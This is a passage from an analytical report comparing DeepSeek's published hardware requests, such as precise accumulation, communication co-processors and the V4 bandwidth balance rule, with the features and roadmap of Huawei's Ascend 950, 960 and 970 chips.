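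DeepSeek addressed its suggestions to hardware makers in general, so they are a fair guide to what it wants from any chip that runs its models, but not to which changes it privately asked Huawei to make. It is unlikely to have published anything that gave away its plans for unreleased models. The 2024 and 2025 suggestions came from work on Nvidia's H800, so they leave out problems that occur only on Ascend. By the time of the V4 report, DeepSeek had tested the kernel in question on both Nvidia and Ascend chips.

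### More precise arithmetic

DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, which no developer of a large open model had done before, according to Zhao and colleagues. It therefore ran into the weaknesses of 8-bit hardware early.

Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is the sum of many products. The matrix units in Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H800, take 32 products at a time, shift them to line up with the largest, and cut off everything past the 13th bit after the binary point. If the largest product is about 1, any product smaller than about 1/8,000 is lost. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps 23 bits, which lowers that threshold to about 1/8,000,000. These losses can add up because a large model sums thousands of products for every result. When DeepSeek tested this on random matrices, with 4,096 products in each sum, the largest relative error was nearly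 2%.

DeepSeek worked around the problem in software. After every 128 products, its kernels move the running total out of the matrix units and continue the sum in 32-bit precision elsewhere on the chip. In 2024 DeepSeek asked chipmakers for matrix units that keep more bits. Zhao and colleagues were more specific in 2025, suggesting either 32-bit accumulation or a precision the user can set. With adjustable precision, a company could use high precision for training and a faster setting for inference.

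DeepSeek also asked for matrix units that take in scaling factors along with the numbers and finish the whole sum internally. An 8-bit number covers a narrow range, so if a whole matrix shares one scaling factor, a single very large value can push most of the others towards zero. DeepSeek therefore gave every run of 128 activations (the values that pass between layers) and every 128-by-128 block of parameters its own factor. Hopper's matrix units can't apply these factors, so the chip has to move partial results to its general-purpose units for scaling, and the matrix units lose time to these transfers.

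Zhao and colleagues describe the scaling overhead as large but give no figure for it. They report that in tests on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, 8-bit training with both workarounds came within 0.25% of the accuracy of 16-bit training. Software had already recovered most of the lost accuracy, so better hardware would mainly have made training faster and the kernels simpler.

By 2025, Nvidia already had a product that met the request for scaling. Zhao and colleagues point to its Blackwell chips, which support microscaling formats directly. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, nine months before DeepSeek published its first list, so the list can't have been the reason Nvidia added this support.

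### Number conversion and smaller formats

In December 2024, DeepSeek made two requests about converting numbers to 8 bits. A Hopper chip reads a 16-bit activation from memory, converts it to 8 bits, writes it back and later reads it again for the multiplication, which moves four bytes per value. Converting the number on its way in from memory would move only the original two bytes, so DeepSeek estimated that memory traffic for this step would fall by about half. DeepSeek also asked for a way to read a matrix by columns instead of rows. Training needs both, and Hopper currently has to undo the scaling, rearrange the matrix, scale it again and store the result.

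The 2025 paper adds a request for circuits that compress and decompress numbers as they enter and leave the network. The request follows from DeepSeek's experience with the logarithmic format, which it gave up because conversion took too long. V3 sends each number to an expert in 8 bits and gets it back in 16, a total of 24. An 8-bit return trip would cut the traffic by a third, and a 10-bit one by a quarter. Zhao and colleagues found that the 10-bit version of the format was about as accurate as 16 bits on the return trip. However, they only simulated the exchange, on dense models with around 7 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the format would work in a model as large as V3.

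DeepSeek has since moved to even fewer bits, storing the parameters of V4's routed experts in 4. But current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. According to the V4 report, future hardware could in theory do the mixed multiplication a third more efficiently. A chip designer could easily read this as a request, though DeepSeek didn't include it among its formal proposals.

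DeepSeek doesn't seem to want a number format of its own, though, and it probably isn't asking Huawei for one that only Ascend would support. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains that DeepSeek uses MXFP4, an open industry standard, for the part of the model that picks which earlier tokens to attend to. Other 4-bit formats were more accurate in its tests, but DeepSeek wanted the model to run on as many kinds of hardware as possible. It chose a more accurate format for the main KV cache because the chip converts those numbers back before multiplying them and needs no special matrix circuits.

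### A processor for communication

The 20 compute cores that an H800 could lose to communication during training make up about 15% of its 132.

The cores have to do this work because the H800 communicates over two separate networks. Nvidia's NVLink connects the eight chips inside a server, and InfiniBand connects the servers. When a token arrives over InfiniBand for an expert on a neighbouring chip, a compute core has to take it out of the receiving buffer and forward it over NVLink. Cores also arrange the data in memory, convert it between number formats and add up the experts' results on the way back, and their matrix units sit idle during all this work.

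The loss mainly affects training. For inference, DeepSeek leaves the exchange between experts entirely to the network cards, which can transfer data without occupying the compute cores.

In 2024, DeepSeek asked for a co-processor to take over these tasks. It also wanted the two networks to look like one to the programmer, so that a core could read from any chip in the cluster, or send the same data to several chips, with one simple command. The 2025 paper describes possible hardware in more detail. A network card or a separate input/output die would connect to both networks and forward packets between them. It would also copy tokens that have several destinations and sum the results that come back. This would free the compute cores from that work and remove the need for much of the complicated code that DeepSeek had to write for them.

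Zhao and colleagues mention several emerging technologies that could help merge the two networks. One is UnifiedBus, Huawei's protocol for connecting chips within and between units, which they call a novel approach. DeepSeek's engineers were therefore already following Huawei's network designs by May 2025.

Synchronisation is a related problem. When one chip writes data into another's memory, it also sets a flag to signal that the data are ready. The flag mustn't arrive before the data, so the sender sets it only after receiving confirmation that the data have arrived. This takes a full network round trip and can hold up the sender's other work. Zhao and colleagues proposed that the receiving hardware keep a small map of which data have arrived and enforce the order itself, so that the sender wouldn't have to wait.

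### Faster links and shorter delays

In DeepSeek's papers, the clearest argument for faster links is Zhao and colleagues' calculation of an idealised speed limit for V3, based only on the traffic between experts. The system splits its work into two batches so that one can compute while the other communicates. The batches take turns on the network, so each layer takes at least as long as two exchanges. The table shows each step of the calculation for the two link speeds.

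| | 50 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 120.96 µs | 6.72 µs |
| One layer (two exchanges) | 241.92 µs | 13.44 µs |
| All 61 layers | 14.76 ms | 0.82 ms |
| Highest possible speed | 67 tokens/s | About 1,200 tokens/s |

The links in the second column are 18 times as fast, and so is the model, but only if computation never takes longer than communication. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that in practice attention usually takes up most of the time, because users' conversations are long. They also say that nobody has tested the higher figure. The calculation shows that slow links can limit an MoE model's speed, but it greatly overstates how much a user would gain from fast ones.

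It also leaves out delay, the time that even a tiny message needs to reach its destination. Zhao and colleagues measured delays of 2.8 to 3.7 microseconds over InfiniBand and 3.33 microseconds over NVLink. The faster the links become, the more a chipmaker can gain by cutting this delay. It adds little to an exchange of 121 microseconds, but adding 3.33 microseconds to each exchange of 6.72 microseconds would lower the limit from about 1,200 tokens a second to about 800.

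Many of the 2025 suggestions are meant to reduce delays. Zhao and colleagues want network circuits in the same package as the chip, and accelerators that can start a transfer without going through the server's main processor. They also want better Ethernet. The version used for AI clusters is much cheaper than InfiniBand, and its switches typically have 128 ports instead of 64, but messages took 3.6 to 5.6 microseconds in DeepSeek's measurements. The paper suggests switches without the Ethernet features that AI doesn't need. It also recommends routing that spreads traffic over several paths, because the standard method often sends many streams down the same link.

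Different kinds of traffic can also compete for the same connection. During inference, a server may load KV cache from its main memory at tens of gigabytes a second, which can fill the connection that the chip also needs for expert traffic. Zhao and colleagues report that this competition causes sudden delays, but they don't say how long the delays last. DeepSeek asked for hardware that lets programmers give the more urgent traffic priority.

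One of DeepSeek's networking requests, mainly about cost, is for network cards that can use several separate networks, called planes, at once and put packets back in order when they arrive by different routes. DeepSeek built its V3 cluster with eight planes and connected each of the eight chips in a server to a different plane. By the paper's estimate, this design can connect 16,384 chips for about $4,390 each, compared with $7,500 in a conventional network with three layers of switches. Training ran at practically the same speed as on a single-plane network, about 273 billion tokens a day.

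### Reliability, memory and host processors

Zhao and colleagues also asked for better protection against silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error. Memory chips can correct simple errors, but some errors escape these checks, and faulty calculations may leave no trace. In a long training run, such an error can spread through the model before anyone notices. The paper gives no error rate, but it recommends extra hardware checks and diagnostic tools that customers can run themselves. These tools would be particularly useful to a company training on an unfamiliar chip, because its engineers could tell sooner whether the hardware or their own code caused a run to fail.

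Zhao and colleagues also estimate that large models' memory needs grow by more than 1,000% a year, while the capacity of fast memory such as HBM grows by less than 50%. They suggest stacking memory directly on top of the processor, which would make it much faster but limit how much fits. They also mention building a system from a whole silicon wafer instead of cutting it into chips. Both ideas would require new manufacturing methods, so they are more like suggestions for the industry's direction than requests for the next chip.

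The paper also covers the CPUs that coordinate each server. Using the links between the CPUs and the accelerators at full capacity takes about a terabyte per second of memory bandwidth, which conventional server memory struggles to supply. DeepSeek would prefer to connect the CPUs through the same fast network that links the accelerators. Huawei designs entire supernodes, so it could make this change without waiting for another supplier.

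### The V4 balance rule

In the V4 report, DeepSeek set an upper limit on the bandwidth it needs for a kernel that computes and communicates at the same time. In such a kernel, communication adds no time as long as it finishes before the computation does.

Let C be the number of operations a chip can perform per second, and B the number of bytes its links can carry per second. If a task requires V<sub>comp</sub> operations and V<sub>comm</sub> bytes of communication, the computation takes V<sub>comp</sub> ÷ C seconds and the communication takes V<sub>comm</sub> ÷ B. The communication stays hidden if

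V<sub>comm</sub> ÷ B ≤ V<sub>comp</sub> ÷ C, which is the same as C ÷ B ≤ V<sub>comp</sub> ÷ V<sub>comm</sub>.

Both volumes follow from the design of the model. A token is a list of h numbers, and each expert processes it with three matrices of h × d numbers, where d is the width of the expert's inner layer. Every number in a matrix requires one multiplication and one addition, so each matrix takes 2hd operations and the expert takes 6hd. The token travels to the expert at one byte per number and comes back at two, which makes 3h bytes. Therefore

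C ÷ B ≤ 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d.

In V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, d is 3,072, so the limit is 6,144 operations per byte. At that limit, one gigabyte per second of bandwidth is enough to hide the communication for about 6.1 trillion operations per second.

By this rule, a hypothetical chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second would need links of about 163 gigabytes a second. At 50 gigabytes a second, communication would take more than three times as long as computation, and the chip would spend most of its time waiting. At 900, communication would take less than a fifth as long as computation, and doubling the bandwidth again would gain nothing. DeepSeek therefore advised vendors to aim for the balance point and put any remaining silicon area to better use, such as adding more matrix units.

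The 2025 calculation assumed that computation was never the bottleneck, so faster links always made the model faster. The V4 rule takes the chip's computing speed as given. By either method, 50 gigabytes a second is far too little for a fast chip. The results differ at high link speeds, where the V4 rule is more realistic for a system that serves many users at once.

The rule also depends heavily on the model, specifically on the width of its experts and its number formats, because the size and number of tokens cancel out. If DeepSeek made its experts half as wide, the same chip would need twice the bandwidth. If it returned results in one byte per number instead of two, the chip would need a third less. DeepSeek could usefully share such plans with Huawei in private. A chip with slower arithmetic also needs less bandwidth, which helps Huawei because it can't use the most advanced manufacturing.

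Other customers may have good reason to want more bandwidth. The rule covers only the traffic between experts, but chips also use their links to transfer KV cache and to combine results during training. Some developers split each matrix across several chips, which takes much more communication, so links designed around V4-Pro alone would suit them badly. DeepSeek avoided splitting matrices this way when it trained V3 because the H800's links were too slow.

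### Power, signalling and a simpler activation function

The other three proposals in the V4 report come from the same kernel, which fuses the steps of an MoE layer into one program. Ordinary kernels tend to use either the matrix units or the network heavily at any one time. The fused kernel keeps both busy, along with the memory, and together they can draw more power than the chip's limit, which forces it to slow down. DeepSeek calls this a key limit on performance, though it doesn't say how much speed is lost, and asks for enough spare power to run all three at once. Engineers can still address part of the problem after tape-out by improving cooling and power supply.

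DeepSeek also wants chips to signal each other faster. The natural way to send a token to an expert is to push it, where the sender writes the data to the other chip and then notifies it. But the fused kernel sends data in many small portions, and each would need its own notification. Those delays would add up, so DeepSeek has the receiving chip fetch the data instead. Faster signals would make pushing practical and let programmers use simpler communication patterns. This request resembles the 2025 one for hardware synchronisation, because in both cases the data travel quickly but confirming their arrival takes too long.

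DeepSeek's last proposal is an activation function that uses no exponentials or division. The activation function is a small calculation that each expert performs between its matrix multiplications. V4 uses one called SwiGLU, which needs an exponential and a division for every value. Both are slow compared with multiplication, and the matrix units can sit idle until they finish.

The activation function is an odd item in a list for hardware vendors, because DeepSeek can change it without anyone's help, but the choice does affect the chip. If the main models no longer needed fast exponentials in their experts, designers could leave out some of the circuits that compute them. They couldn't remove them all, because attention normally uses exponentials too. A simpler function might also make the model slightly worse, and a chipmaker would want to see other labs adopt it before relying on it.

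### Which requests persisted

A request may be missing from a later paper because chipmakers met it, because DeepSeek found a way around it, or because it was off the paper's subject. The last reason is especially likely for the V4 paper, whose four proposals all concern one kernel. If a request is missing there, that is only weak evidence that DeepSeek no longer wants it.

1. More precise accumulation appears in 2024 and 2025. By 2025, DeepSeek was willing to accept a precision that users can adjust.
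2. Scaling inside the matrix units also appears in both years, although Nvidia was already offering it by 2025.
3. Converting and rearranging numbers on their way from memory appears only in 2024.
4. Compression circuits for network traffic appear only in 2025.
5. A communication co-processor appears in 2024, and in much more detail in 2025. The V4 proposals don't mention it.
6. Merging the fast and slow networks follows the same pattern. V4 no longer limits each token to four servers, so DeepSeek has at least found a way to train without that restriction.
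7. Link speed changed the most. In 2025, DeepSeek stressed how much an MoE model could gain from very fast links, and in 2026 it told vendors when to stop adding bandwidth.
8. Faster coordination between chips is the only request from 2025 that clearly returns in V4, where hardware synchronisation has become faster signalling.
9. Traffic priorities, better error detection, stacked memory and closer links to the host processor appear only in 2025.
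10. Power headroom is new in V4, because the fused kernel puts every part of the chip under load at the same time.
11. The simpler activation function is also new in V4, and it is the only item on the list that DeepSeek could carry out alone.

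## Which of DeepSeek's requests can be seen in Ascend chips?

The Ascend 950 has five features that DeepSeek asked for in its papers, including number formats with built-in scaling, an engine for communication and a single protocol for its networks. However, Huawei had probably settled most of the design before DeepSeek published its first list, and each of the five has another plausible explanation. Neither company appears to have said that Huawei added a particular feature at DeepSeek's request. If DeepSeek has influenced Huawei's chips, the effect is more likely to appear in the 970, which Huawei plans for 2028.

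### The Ascend 950

Most public information about the 950 comes from two Huawei documents. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a keynote at the company's Connect conference, sets out the main targets, and a later white paper describes the architecture.

Each 950 package contains two compute dies and two input/output dies. The full design has 36 subsystems, each with one matrix core and two vector cores. Shan and Patel found the same arrangement in a 950PR by timing each core's memory reads. The cores fell into two groups, one for each compute die.

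Only some dies and memory stacks meet the full specification, so Huawei sells several versions and pairs weaker compute dies with weaker memory. The table gives the white paper's figures, in trillions of operations a second (TFLOP/s).

| | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Prefill and recommendation | Decode and training |
| Matrix cores | 28 or 32 | 28, 32 or 36 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 804 or 919 TFLOP/s | Up to 1,034 TFLOP/s |
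| 4-bit arithmetic | 1,561 or 1,784 TFLOP/s | Up to 2,007 TFLOP/s |
| Memory | 112 or 128 GB | 96 or 144 GB |
| Memory speed | 1.4 or 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |

In the keynote, Xu promised 1,000 TFLOP/s at 8 bits for the whole series. The 950PR falls 8 to 20% short of that.

The 950 can multiply 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers. The 910C could do neither, although it supported 8-bit integers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. The new formats are FP8, the microscaling formats MXFP8 and MXFP4, and HiF8, Huawei's own format, which Xu described as nearly as precise as 16 bits.

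Huawei also gave the chip more vector computing power and a second way to program it. Earlier Ascend chips applied one instruction to a long row of values, which works badly when the data are scattered in memory. The 950 can also run many small threads that each fetch and process their own data, as Nvidia's chips do.

To help with scattered data, Huawei cut the smallest block of memory the chip can read from 512 bytes to 128. If a program needs 100 bytes from a random place, the older chip wastes about four-fifths of what it reads. The gain is smaller for larger records. DeepSeek-V3's KV cache takes up about 1,150 bytes per token in each layer, so fetching one entry would mean reading 1,536 bytes with the old block size and 1,152 with the new one, a quarter less.

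Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 351x*, a guide for programmers, describes another change. In the previous architecture, matrix and vector cores communicated through the chip's main memory. The new one has a direct path from the buffer that holds the matrix core's results to the vector cores' own memory. The guide doesn't name the 950, but the core ratio, 128-byte access and HiF8 support it describes all match that chip.

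Shan and colleagues describe a dedicated engine for communication between chips. It can read data from another chip, add it to local data and store the result without occupying the matrix or vector cores. On older Ascend chips, these cores had to pass such jobs to a small on-chip processor, which then instructed a data-copying unit.

The chip connects to others through 18 ports, each carrying 56 gigabytes a second in each direction. Together they provide 1,008 gigabytes a second each way, or about 2 terabytes a second in total, 2.5 times as much as the 910C. The ports use UnifiedBus 2.0, which can also run over Ethernet between supernodes.

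### The 960 and later chips

In 2025 Huawei planned a single Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027. At the Connect conference on 17 September 2026, rotating chair David Wang announced that it would be split into two chips. *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026) reports that the 960DT will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter early. The 970 follows in 2028 and the 980 in 2029.

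"Ready" may not mean that customers can buy the chip in quantity. 王 (2026), in *华为轮值董事长汪涛：昇腾960芯片将提前至2027年一季度发布*, says the 960DT will go on the market in the first quarter of 2027, but the supernodes built on the 960 will come later. 王 gives the third quarter of 2027 for the liquid-cooled version. 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, gives the third quarter for an air-cooled version and the fourth for the liquid-cooled one.

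| | 950DT | 960 | 970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 1,000 TFLOP/s | 2,000 TFLOP/s | 4,000 TFLOP/s |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 2,000 TFLOP/s | 4,000 TFLOP/s | 8,000 TFLOP/s |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed | 4 TB/s | 9.6 TB/s | 14.4 TB/s |
| Links, both directions | 2 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s | 4 TB/s |

These are rounded targets from 2025. The memory and link figures for the 960 and 970 come from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. Xu promised only that the 960 would double the 950's memory speed, which would make it 8 terabytes a second, but ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) repeats the higher figure of 9.6 for the 960DT.

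The 960's link speed is harder to establish. Xu said that the chip would have twice as many ports as the 950, which suggests 4 terabytes a second. But he also said that the 970 would reach 4 terabytes a second by doubling the 960's bandwidth, which implies about 2 for the 960. The plans for the 960 supernode support the lower figure, because they give 15,488 chips a total of 34 petabytes a second, or about 2.2 terabytes each. The 960 could have twice as many ports as the 950 without twice the bandwidth if each port is slower.

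The lower figure, 2.2 terabytes a second, is the better estimate, though the check supporting it is weak. It implies 1.1 terabytes a second in each direction. According to newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), a copy of Huawei's press release, the Atlas 960E supernode that Huawei presented in 2026 has 5,500 optical engines that each carry 7.2 terabits a second. That is about 1.2 terabytes a second for each of its 4,096 chips. The comparison is rough because some links use copper and some of the engines may sit in switches.

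It is also unclear whether Huawei has raised the 960's computing speed. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reports that the 960PR's 4-bit performance is double what was expected. But the Atlas 960E's total of 16 million TFLOP/s at 4 bits is about 3,900 TFLOP/s per chip, which only matches the 2025 target. Either the 960PR is much faster than the chip in that supernode, or "double" means double the 950's performance.

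### Requests and features compared

The table compares DeepSeek's published requests with these chips. The first date is when DeepSeek published the request, and the second is when the Ascend feature became public. The table leaves out the simpler activation function, which isn't a hardware feature.

| Request | Ascend feature | Dates | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| More precise accumulation | Precision inside the matrix core not disclosed | Dec 2024 / none | Unknown |
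| Scaling inside the matrix units | MXFP8 and MXFP4 in the 950 | Dec 2024 / Sept 2025 | Matched |
| Converting and rearranging numbers in transit | Conversion as results leave the matrix core | Dec 2024 / undated | Partly matched |
| Communication co-processor | Communication engine in the 950 | Dec 2024 / by June 2026 | Matched |
| One network instead of two | UnifiedBus | Dec 2024 / by May 2025 | Matched |
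| Compression of network traffic | None described | May 2025 / none | Unknown |
| Faster links | 2 TB/s in the 950, up from 0.8 | May 2025 / Sept 2025 | Matched |
| Shorter delays | Promised delay of 2.1 microseconds | May 2025 / Sept 2025 | Partly matched |
| Hardware ordering and faster signals | None described | May 2025 and Apr 2026 / none | Unknown |
| Several network planes | Four-plane network for 960 clusters | May 2025 / Sept 2026 | Partly matched |
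| Traffic priorities | None described | May 2025 / none | Unknown |
| Detection of silent errors | Fault detection on links only | May 2025 / Sept 2025 | Partly matched |
| Host processors on the fast network | UnifiedBus also connects CPUs | May 2025 / 2025 | Matched |
| Memory on top of the processor | HBM beside the processor | May 2025 / Sept 2025 | Not matched |
| No more link bandwidth than the model needs | About six times what V4-Pro needs | Apr 2026 / Sept 2025 | Not matched |
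| Spare power for mixed workloads | None described | Apr 2026 / none | Unknown |
| Faster 4-bit by 8-bit multiplication | Speed not disclosed | Apr 2026 / none | Unknown |

Ascend's handling of scaling closely matches DeepSeek's request, because with microscaling formats the matrix units take the scaling factors as input. DeepSeek-V3 used one factor for every 128 activations, while the microscaling standard uses one for every 32 values, but a programmer can cover 128 values by giving four neighbouring blocks the same factor.

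The verdict on accumulation is "unknown" because the format of a result doesn't reveal how precisely the chip calculated it. The programmers' guide indicates that the matrix core can output 32-bit numbers, but so can Nvidia's Hopper chips, whose sums are less precise than that. Someone with a 950 could settle the question by multiplying matrices chosen to expose lost bits. If the precision is low, the direct path between the cores should at least reduce the overhead of DeepSeek's workaround, because the partial sums could go straight to the vector cores.

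DeepSeek wanted the hardware to convert numbers as they come in from memory. The Ascend hardware can convert results to 8 bits as they leave the matrix core. This saves a later trip through memory if the next step can use the results immediately, but often a vector calculation has to come first. Huawei doesn't list this conversion unit among the version's new features, so it probably existed already.

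The communication engine does much of the work that DeepSeek wanted to take off the compute cores. It can move data between chips and sum results, but the published description does not mention sending one token to several destinations. It is also unclear how much of V4's expert traffic uses the engine. Shan and colleagues found that V4 runs on the 950DT with fused operators, which combine communication and computation in one kernel, a technique Huawei introduced in 2024.

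Delays are hard to compare because the companies may measure them differently. DeepSeek measured about 3.3 microseconds over NVLink. Xu promised 2.1 microseconds for Huawei's new supernodes, but the 1,024-chip system Huawei showed in July 2026 had a round-trip delay of 3 microseconds, according to 董. Huawei now promises 2 microseconds for the 960 supernode.

Huawei has focused its reliability work on the links. Its optical connections detect a fault and switch to another path within hundreds of nanoseconds, without disrupting programs. This helps keep a training run going but wouldn't catch a matrix core adding two numbers incorrectly, one of the kinds of error DeepSeek wanted to detect.

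### Testing the matches by date

Huawei announced the 950's number formats, memory and link speed nine months after DeepSeek published its first requests in the V3 report, which is too soon for the requests to have shaped the chip's basic design. The first 950PR card (covered in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*, 2026) went on sale in March 2026. If fabrication, debugging and ramp-up took the usual time, Huawei would have sent the chip to the factory around the first half of 2025 and frozen the RTL code some months earlier. The design was therefore final or nearly final when the V3 report appeared.

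The May 2025 paper came later still, and the V4 report appeared after the first 950PR cards had gone on sale. These dates don't rule out earlier private requests. But Liang made the earliest known request at the December 2024 meeting, and it concerned the speed of a supernode built from older chips.

UnifiedBus is the clearest example of a Huawei technology that matches DeepSeek's requests but didn't result from them. Xu dated the research to 2019, and supernodes with the first version began shipping in March 2025. Two months later, DeepSeek's engineers cited UnifiedBus in their paper as a promising way to merge networks, so Huawei's work may have influenced DeepSeek's thinking on that point. Huawei designed the protocol to connect CPUs, memory and storage as well as accelerators, which also explains the match with DeepSeek's request about host processors.

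Other matches follow industry trends. For example, Nvidia supported microscaling formats before DeepSeek's first list. Shan and colleagues compare the communication engine with those in Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, so Huawei could have copied the idea from either or reached it independently. Huawei's older communication method was slow enough to justify a replacement anyway.

Huawei also had its own reason to build faster links, apart from DeepSeek's requests. Xu explained that the company tries to gain performance by connecting more chips because it lacks access to the most advanced manufacturing. Epoch AI describes the same strategy in the roadmap Huawei presented at a 2026 engineering conference, which calls for more computing power in each chip and far more chips in each system. Huawei says that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in large clusters of ordinary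 eight-chip servers. 杨 reports that in Huawei's simulation of a 100,000-chip cluster, supernodes of about 4,000 chips raised the share of computing power that training actually used by a factor of 2.75, though this is a vendor's simulation of its own product.

The two-memory design suits DeepSeek, which runs prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, but Xu justified it by citing the cost of memory and the needs of recommendation systems at internet companies. Those systems also fetch many small records from scattered places in memory, so they could explain the 128-byte access too. DeepSeek doesn't ask for smaller reads in its papers, although its newer models benefit from them because they attend only to selected earlier tokens.

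Only the four-plane network became public long enough after DeepSeek's request to give Huawei comfortable time to act on it. DeepSeek asked for better support for such networks in May 2025, and Huawei presented its own plan, for clusters of up to 512,000 chips, 16 months later. Cluster layout can change late in development, so DeepSeek's advice could have arrived in time. But the match is weak evidence of influence, because using several planes is an obvious way to build a very large network with few layers of switches, and Huawei has been designing networks for decades.

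### What Huawei has said about customer requests

Xu came closest to acknowledging outside influence in the 2025 keynote, saying that customers had raised many problems with Ascend after DeepSeek released its models openly, and that they "keep giving us great suggestions". But Xu was speaking about customers in general and did not link any of the 950's features to a customer's request.

Huawei's formal response to that feedback was mostly about software, and none of it required a change to a chip. Huawei promised to open parts of CANN's compiler and publish the rest of CANN's code, along with its development tools and its own language models. It also said it would make its money from hardware.

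The keynote shows that DeepSeek's models had become important to Huawei's engineers before the 960 was finished. From January to the end of April 2025, the engineers worked to make the 910B and 910C fast enough for the sudden demand. Huawei could have learned from that work what DeepSeek's models needed, even without requests from DeepSeek. This would make DeepSeek's influence hard to identify, because a feature that suits its models could still be Huawei's idea.

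### The V4 balance rule on real chips

Anyone can apply the V4 report's balance rule to a published specification. V4-Pro's limit is 6,144 operations per byte. For the top version of the 950DT at 8 bits, the ratio is

1,034 trillion operations per second ÷ 1,008 billion bytes per second ≈ 1,026 operations per byte.

The calculation uses one-way bandwidth because a chip sends and receives at the same time. On average, it sends as many bytes as it receives, so each direction has to carry the full volume in the rule.

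The 950DT is far below the limit, so its links are about six times as fast as V4-Pro's expert traffic requires. By DeepSeek's rule, about 168 gigabytes a second would be enough, which three of the 18 ports could carry. Communication would take a sixth as long as computation, so Huawei could have used some of the links' silicon for more matrix units or left it out to save money.

In practice, the surplus is smaller. The host processor and the Ethernet connections share up to six of the ports. If they use all six, the ratio rises to about 1,540, a quarter of the limit. Liao (2025) explained in a Hot Chips talk that large UnifiedBus systems use meshes, in which neighbouring chips have faster connections than distant ones. A token may then have to pass through other chips and use their bandwidth too. But even if every token crossed three links, communication would take only half as long as computation.

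The surplus also depends on how Huawei packages the chip. On the Atlas 350 card, four 950PRs can connect directly to each other at a combined 159 gigabytes a second per card in each direction. That makes the ratio about 5,060, close to the limit.

At 4 bits, the 950DT performs 2,007 trillion operations a second, or 1,991 operations per byte. Its links would still be about three times as fast as necessary. V4 doesn't reach this speed when it multiplies 4-bit parameters by 8-bit activations, so 1,026 operations per byte is more realistic for now. But some engineers already run V4 on Nvidia chips with both values in 4 bits. If the tokens were also sent to the experts in 4 bits, the smaller transfers would raise the limit to about 7,370 operations per byte.

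For comparison, the 2025 keynote gives enough figures to estimate the ratio for Nvidia's NVL144, a system then planned for late 2026. Xu said that Huawei's 8,192-chip supernode would have 6.7 times the NVL144's computing power and 62 times its link bandwidth. The supernode's totals were 8 million TFLOP/s at 8 bits and 16.3 petabytes a second, counting both directions together. If Xu compared the systems at 8 bits, the NVL144 would have about 1.2 million TFLOP/s of computing power and 131 terabytes a second of bandwidth in each direction, or roughly 9,100 operations per byte.

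| System | Operations per byte, 8 bits | Operations per byte, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 950DT, top version | 1,026 | 1,991 |
| 960, with 2.2 TB/s links | About 1,800 | About 3,600 |
| 960, with 4 TB/s links | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 970 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia NVL144 | About 9,100 | Not calculated |
| Limit for V4-Pro | 6,144 | 6,144 |

At full speed, Nvidia's NVL144 would spend about one and a half times as long on V4-Pro's expert traffic as on the experts' calculations. Chips rarely reach full speed, and if the NVL144 computed at two-thirds of its maximum, communication and computation would take equally long. Nvidia's design is therefore much closer to DeepSeek's balance point than Huawei's is. The Nvidia system isn't slower as a result, because it has far more computing power per chip and its links per chip are nearly as fast as the 950DT's. The 950DT falls so far below the limit mainly because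 its computing is slow relative to its links.

The 910C, an older design, already had more than twice the bandwidth that the rule requires, so DeepSeek wasn't the reason Huawei adopted this balance. A supernode of 384 of these chips performs 300,000 TFLOP/s, presumably at 16 bits, and each chip's links carry 392 gigabytes a second in each direction. That is about 2,000 operations per byte, while the limit for V4-Pro with 16-bit traffic would be 4,608.

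Other kinds of traffic explain why Huawei wants so much bandwidth. Liao presented an estimate of the data that chips exchange in training: 42 gigabytes for expert parallelism, 1,350 for splitting individual matrices across chips, and about 8,570 for splitting long texts across chips. Expert traffic was less than half a percent of the total. Huawei apparently designed its links for developers who split their models and texts in these ways, as well as for those who train MoE models as DeepSeek does.

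Huawei announced its targets for the 960 and 970 in September 2025, seven months before the V4 report, so they can't have been a response to its publication. If the 960's links carry 2.2 terabytes a second, Huawei doubled the computing speed and left the bandwidth almost unchanged, which is roughly what DeepSeek recommends in the report. DeepSeek might have given that advice privately before September, though it still argued for faster links in its May 2025 paper.

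### Which chips Huawei's engineers could still have affected

On 17 September 2026, a month before The Information's article, Huawei announced that it had completed development preparations for the whole 960 series ahead of schedule (杨, 2026, *2026华为全联接大会*). Huawei did not say whether both chips had reached tape-out, but with these preparations complete, large changes to either chip were unlikely after that date.

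The **960DT** must have been at the factory by then, or very nearly. Fabrication on an advanced process, assembly and testing take about 18 to 28 weeks, and only 28 weeks remained until the end of March 2027. The work on V4 in spring 2026 probably also came too late to change anything but the chip's firmware and other software.

The engineers who helped with R2 in 2025 had a better chance of influencing the 960. Huawei planned at the time to release the chip in late 2027, so its architects could expect to keep the design open until well into 2026. They might have used what went wrong with R2 to improve error handling, synchronisation or the communication engine. Huawei then brought the 960DT forward by three quarters, which shortened that period and probably forced it to turn down later requests. The only new number format Huawei has announced for the 960 is HiF4, its own 4-bit format. DeepSeek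 is unlikely to have asked for it, because it prefers the open MXFP4 standard.

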